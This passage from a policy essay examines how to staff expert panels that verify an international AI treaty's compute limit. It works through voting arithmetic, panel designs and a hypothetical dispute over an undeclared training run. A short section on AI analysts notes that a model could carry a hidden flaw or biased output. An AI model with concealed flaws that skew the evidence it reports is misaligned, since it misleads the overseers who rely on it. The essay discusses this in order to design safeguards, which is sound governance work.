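| People whom either state refuses | 67% | 12 | 18 |

The ban on current employees shrinks the pool most, from 1,000 to 200. But lifting it would probably add far fewer people than the number in the last column, because nearly all employees own shares in their company and would fail the third filter. The treaty body would gain more by accepting nationals of the two states, which would raise the roster from 12 to 40. It could also recover some of the shareholders, without much loss of independence, by helping them sell their shares.

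The overlap between filters matters in the other direction too. Of the 200 people who no longer work for a developer, 80 left recently and 100 hold shares. Multiplying the pass rates for these two filters (60% and 50%) leaves 60 people, but this assumes that recent leavers are no more likely than anyone else to hold shares, and they have had less time to sell. If 60 of the 80 hold shares, the filters together remove only 120 people, and the final roster has 16 names instead of 12. If no one were in both groups, the filters would remove 180 people and the roster would have four names. A secretariat should therefore count actual people and use multiplication only for a first guess.

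The starting number is also very uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. The same filters would leave 60 people from a pool of 5,000 and fewer than two from a pool of 150. Many of those who pass would also be busy, as the WTO found when it looked for experts on hormones.

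Twelve may still be enough, because a panel on the disputed run needs this experience in only one or two of its five seats. With one seat and two alternates, each case would need three of the 12. The treaty body could fill the other seats from much larger pools of statisticians, security specialists and evaluators. But it would have to protect those 12, because State A and State B could quickly rule them all out if each could refuse people without limit, as Iran could with nuclear inspectors.

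### How five votes add up

A group of fairly good judges can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose five experts decide by majority vote whether the company broke the limit, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The panel is right if at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 31%, exactly four 36%, and all five 17%, so the panel has an 84% chance of being right. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

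The table compares this panel with others. "Loyal" members always vote for one state, whatever the evidence.

| Panel of five | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Five independent experts, each right 70% of the time | 84% |
| One member loyal to each state, and three independent experts at 70% | 78% |
| Two members loyal to each state, and a chair at 70% | 70% |
| Five independent but less expert members, each right 60% of the time | 68% |
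| Two members loyal to one state, none to the other, and three independent experts at 70% | 66% |

If each side has two loyal members, their votes cancel out and the chair decides alone, so the treaty pays five people but gets only the chair's judgment. Choosing people only for their independence is no better. Five honest members who are each right 60% of the time do slightly worse than one honest chair who is right 70% of the time.

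The lopsided panel in the last row is the most dangerous. When the favoured state is in the right, the panel reaches the correct answer 97% of the time, because only one of the three independent members has to vote for that state. When the state is in the wrong, all three must vote against it, which happens 34% of the time. The 66% is an average that assumes each state is in the right equally often. One loyal member on each side does much less damage, which matters for a treaty whose parties may insist on having one of their own citizens on the panel.

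These calculations overstate how often real panels are right, because five experts rarely make independent mistakes. They read the same logs, learned the subject from the same papers and talk to each other before voting. If they all reason alike, the panel is right 70% of the time, no better than one member. Shared evidence can also mislead them all at once. Suppose the company has altered its records in one case in ten, skilfully enough to fool everyone, and each expert is right 70% of the time in the other nine. The panel's success rate falls from 84% to 75%. Adding members can't raise it above 90%, because the altered records would fool them too.

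A second source of evidence would therefore help more than a sixth expert. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. The company controls its training logs but would find it much harder to alter the electricity supplier's bills as well. Scher and colleagues also propose rerunning some of a company's declared work to see whether the results match. Members could write down their estimates before discussing them, so the first confident speaker doesn't set everyone else's answer.

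### Four ways to fill the seats

A treaty could fill its panels in at least four ways, and their weaknesses differ.

| Design | Expertise | Impartiality | Acceptance by both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only nationals of neutral countries | Limited, since few have run large training jobs | Good, though many work for organisations in one of the two states | Fair, but each state may doubt that outsiders understand its companies |
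| Equal numbers from each side, with a neutral chair | High | Weak if members vote for their own state | Good at first, but the losing state will blame the chair |
| Company specialists who answer questions without voting | The highest and most recent | Poor for the specialists themselves, but they do not decide | Depends on who votes |
| Permanent staff whom the treaty body trains | Good on records and procedure, but can go out of date | Good if no government or company pays them | Fair, depending on who appoints their director |

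Experts from neutral countries are the obvious choice, but they would struggle if a government limited access by citizenship, as the United States did in June 2026. Appointing equal numbers from each side would give each government someone it trusts, but members would find it harder to agree when the evidence concerned one of their own governments, as happened on the UN's North Korea panel.

Company specialists can't make up a whole panel, because other people have to do the voting. The ozone treaty shows how much specialists can add when the question is narrow and their rivals can correct them. Denying them a vote has an advantage over giving them a minority of the votes, as FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, does. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI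 Regulator*, some people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire new interests of their own and the majority stops protecting the public. AI panel members could drift in the same way by taking consultancies, so they should renew their declarations at the start of every case.

Permanent staff have the time to learn procedures and keep records between disputes, as UNMOVIC's inspectors did. Staff should not judge a case they have investigated, because they would have a reason to defend their own work. The third draft of the UN panel's rules barred UN employees from membership, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A treaty could likewise bar its staff from serving on its panel.

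The strongest arrangement combines parts of all four. Permanent staff secure the records and do the first analysis. Five outside experts vote, three from neutral countries (including the chair) and one from each disputing state. Company engineers answer questions but don't vote. If both national members vote as their governments want, the panel is still right 78% of the time under the earlier assumptions. If they vote on the evidence, the figure returns to 84%, and each government will find it harder to dismiss a finding that its own citizen signed.

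### From complaint to report in two months

Most of the work of staffing the panel comes before any dispute. An appointment committee builds the roster. The UN considered such a committee for its own AI panel, and an early draft of the resolution provided for ten members nominated by states, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The next draft dropped the committee, and Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, called that draft "a clear regression". Everyone on the roster has a public declaration of interests, as in the EU, along with a visa, a standing export licence and a written release from any confidentiality agreement.

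State A files its complaint on day one. It might never have done so if State B were a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should open a case automatically, because states rarely accuse a violator backed by a great power. Scher and colleagues would give State B 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Their draft also requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours, so the treaty's staff can seal the logs, chip records and power readings while the two governments are still exchanging letters.

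State B's explanation does not satisfy State A. On day six the appointment committee proposes five members and two alternates for each seat:

- **Large-scale training:** a neutral engineer who left a developer four years ago and has sold the shares.
- **Model evaluation:** a neutral scientist from a government testing institute.
- **Statistics:** a neutral professor, who chairs the panel.
- **Chips and data centres:** a citizen of State B who manages a public supercomputer.
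- **Security:** a citizen of State A who teaches at a university.

For the last two seats, each state offered three of its own citizens from the roster and the other state picked one. This keeps out the most partisan candidates but may also exclude the best ones.

Each state may refuse two people without giving a reason. State B refuses the training engineer, and an alternate with the same experience takes over within three days. State A then objects to the supercomputer manager because the accused company has given money to her institution. Three lawyers who had no part in choosing the panel decide the objection, because a WTO panel once ruled wrongly on objections to its own experts. They find that the money went to a medical laboratory, reject the objection and publish their reasons. The panel starts work on day 14.

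The company says it trained the model for 120 days on 30,000 chips at 29% utilisation, which comes to 9.02 × 10²⁵ operations, below the limit of 10²⁶. But the power readings show that the same chips ran under heavy load for another 24 days. The company replies that it was using them to answer customers' questions. The evaluator compares a copy of the model saved on day 120 with the finished version and finds that the parameters have changed, which doesn't happen when a model is only used to answer questions. The company's engineers then tell the panel that they were using the chips for reinforcement learning, at a utilisation of just 15%.

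The treaty's standing committee on technical standards decided long ago that reinforcement learning counts towards the limit, so nobody can argue about that now. The case depends on one number:

total = 9.02 × 10²⁵ + (30,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 24 days × utilisation)

At 15% the total is 9.95 × 10²⁵ and the run was legal, but at 16% it was a breach. The engineer's experience matters most here, because a statistician might find 15% suspiciously low. The engineer takes the claim seriously, knowing that in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing practice answers, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. To check it, the engineer asks the staff to rerun one day of the work on the same chips. They measure about 25%, with a plausible range of 22% to 28%, which puts the total between 1.04 and 1.08 × 10²⁶.

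On day 45, the panel sends its draft to the company and both governments, which have ten days to reply. The panel lists every change they request and explains why it accepted or refused each one. The North Korea panel did not do this when Russia objected. The final report comes out on day 60. Four members find a breach. The member from State B agrees that training continued for 24 days, but she believes that network faults slowed the original work in a way the rerun did not reproduce, and the report includes her reasons.

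State B may well reject the finding anyway. But the two governments now disagree about a single measurable figure, and State B can ask for a second rerun on a day when the logs show faults. If four members had written only that the company's account was "not credible", neither government could have tested that claim.

### AI models as analysts

Panels will want to use AI for some of this work, since the logs of a large run can fill millions of pages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes an "Evaluation Bot", an AI system that examines sensitive data and releases only a non-sensitive result. It could report to the panel that a log has a gap on day 71 without showing anyone the company's training methods. In June 2025 the paper estimated that such systems would be feasible in one to four years.

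Somebody has to build that system, and the companies with the best models are the ones the treaty regulates. If the accused company built it, using it would be like letting one of the company's employees read the evidence first. If a competitor built it, State B would suspect that its output was exaggerated. A model can also have a hidden flaw that its developer didn't intend, which a declaration of interests wouldn't reveal.

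A panel could reduce this problem by running two models on its own computers, one from each rival country, and having people check every point where the models disagree. Open-weight models from China and the United States would be suitable because the panel could run them without the developers' help. The staff should also check some points where the models agree, and test both models beforehand on logs with known errors. An open-source model would be easier to inspect but probably less capable.

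Using one model for everything would also undo the benefit of having five members. If they all rely on the same summary of the logs, they will all be misled by its mistakes, just as they would be by a forged record. At least one member should work from the original files. The report should cite the log itself and never the model's assessment of it, just as it should never cite the opinion of a rival company's engineer.

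In the longer term, the rivals could develop the tools together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the chair of the EU's AI panel, discusses research and development on verification that both countries would trust, and how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. Concrete claims would help with staffing too, because it is easier to find people who can check whether a chip was running than people who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

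### Cost, delay, leaks and a chair who cannot follow

Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If a treaty body had 40 permanent staff and paid ten of them $1 million each and the rest $130,000, its salaries would total about $14 million a year. Britain alone budgeted several times that for its AI institute. The unequal salaries would probably cause more trouble within the organisation than the total would cause member states. The treaty should also avoid the chemical weapons agency's seven-year limit on employment, which forces experienced people out, though it can still rotate the experts who vote.

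Monitoring every data centre would cost far more than running panels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections are already possible but take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A treaty could leave routine checks to meters and cameras and send people only when the readings look wrong.

Sixty days is slow for AI, though far quicker than the WTO's hormones case. The greater danger is that a company finishes an illegal run while the panel is deciding. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities, and a treaty could let the staff order a similar pause during a case. State A might then make false accusations to hold up State B's companies. A limit on complaints would help, similar to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The treaty could also make the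 accuser pay for the lost computing time if the panel found its evidence worthless.

Companies will object that experts could carry their secrets to competitors. This argument has defeated inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The MIRI draft gives AI companies some reason to worry. Its inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site, but its technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. State A could therefore file a complaint just to learn how State B's companies work.

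A panel should give the governments only its report and the calculations behind it, and leave the logs in the building. The engineer will still remember what the logs contained. A paid cooling-off period after the case would stop the engineer from joining a competitor while that knowledge was fresh. Some leakage is unavoidable, and a developer that wants a licence for very large training runs may have to accept it.

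The hardest objection to answer is that the neutral members may not be skilled enough to judge for themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that someone who verifies an AI system's capabilities has to be. On this view, a statistician from a neutral country would vote with whichever engineer sounded more confident, and the panel's accuracy would be 70%, the same as a single engineer's, instead of 84%.

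The disputed run is a favourable case because much of the evidence is physical. The chair can read a power meter and follow the one-line formula, and needs the engineer only for the 25% figure, which the staff's rerun then tests. A dispute about whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities would have no comparable physical measurement. A panel for such a dispute should have three experienced evaluators instead of one, even if the treaty body has to accept weaker guarantees of independence to find them.

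The treaty body can also measure how well people follow the evidence. Before adding candidates to the roster, it could give them records of old training runs whose true size it knows, with some of the records altered, and ask for a verdict on each run. Public supercomputing centres and open-model projects could supply the first sets of records. A candidate who was right on 14 runs out of 20 would match the 70% in the table. The treaty body could also check whether the candidates all get the same runs wrong, in which case a panel of five would be little more accurate than a single member.
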